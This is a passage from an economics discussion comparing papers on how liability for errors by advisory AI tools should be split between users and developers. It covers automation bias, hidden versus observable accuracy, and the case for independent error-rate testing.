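*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that the user should bear all the liability, provided the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly. The user then puts in the right amount of effort, and the developer makes the right investment.

The results differ mainly because their buyers can see how accurate the AI is. A liable user will pay more for a more accurate AI because it reduces the damages they owe, so the developer has a reason to improve it. De Chiara and colleagues get the same result when they assume that everyone can observe accuracy. The two papers therefore differ less in their economics than in what they assume buyers know. Developers seldom reveal their training data in full, and a hospital can use a tool for years without learning how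 often it fails on the hospital's patients. Hidden accuracy seems the more realistic assumption for most signers, although a large hospital could test a tool before buying it.

Obidzinski and Oytana's conclusion also changes if users overestimate the AI's accuracy, because they then make too little effort even when they bear all the liability. Suppose the surgeon with m = 0.8 uses an AI with ρ = 0.7 but believes ρ is 0.9. She should check the AI's work, but she thinks it is accurate enough that she doesn't need to. The threat of damages doesn't correct this, because she underestimates how often she will have to pay them.

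Moving some liability to the developer directly weakens the user's incentive to make an effort, but it can help indirectly. If buyers exaggerate the value of each improvement in accuracy, the developer spends too much on accuracy so that it can charge them more. Some liability can discourage this overspending, and users may put in more effort when the AI is slightly less accurate. Obidzinski and Oytana show that the overall effect could be positive or negative, so the indirect benefit is a weak basis for a general rule about sharing liability.

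Independent tests with published error rates would be a more direct remedy. They would let buyers pay more for accuracy and give the overconfident surgeon a reason to check. They would help the surgeon with m = 0.15 much less, because that surgeon already knows how reliable the AI is and still can't find most of its errors.
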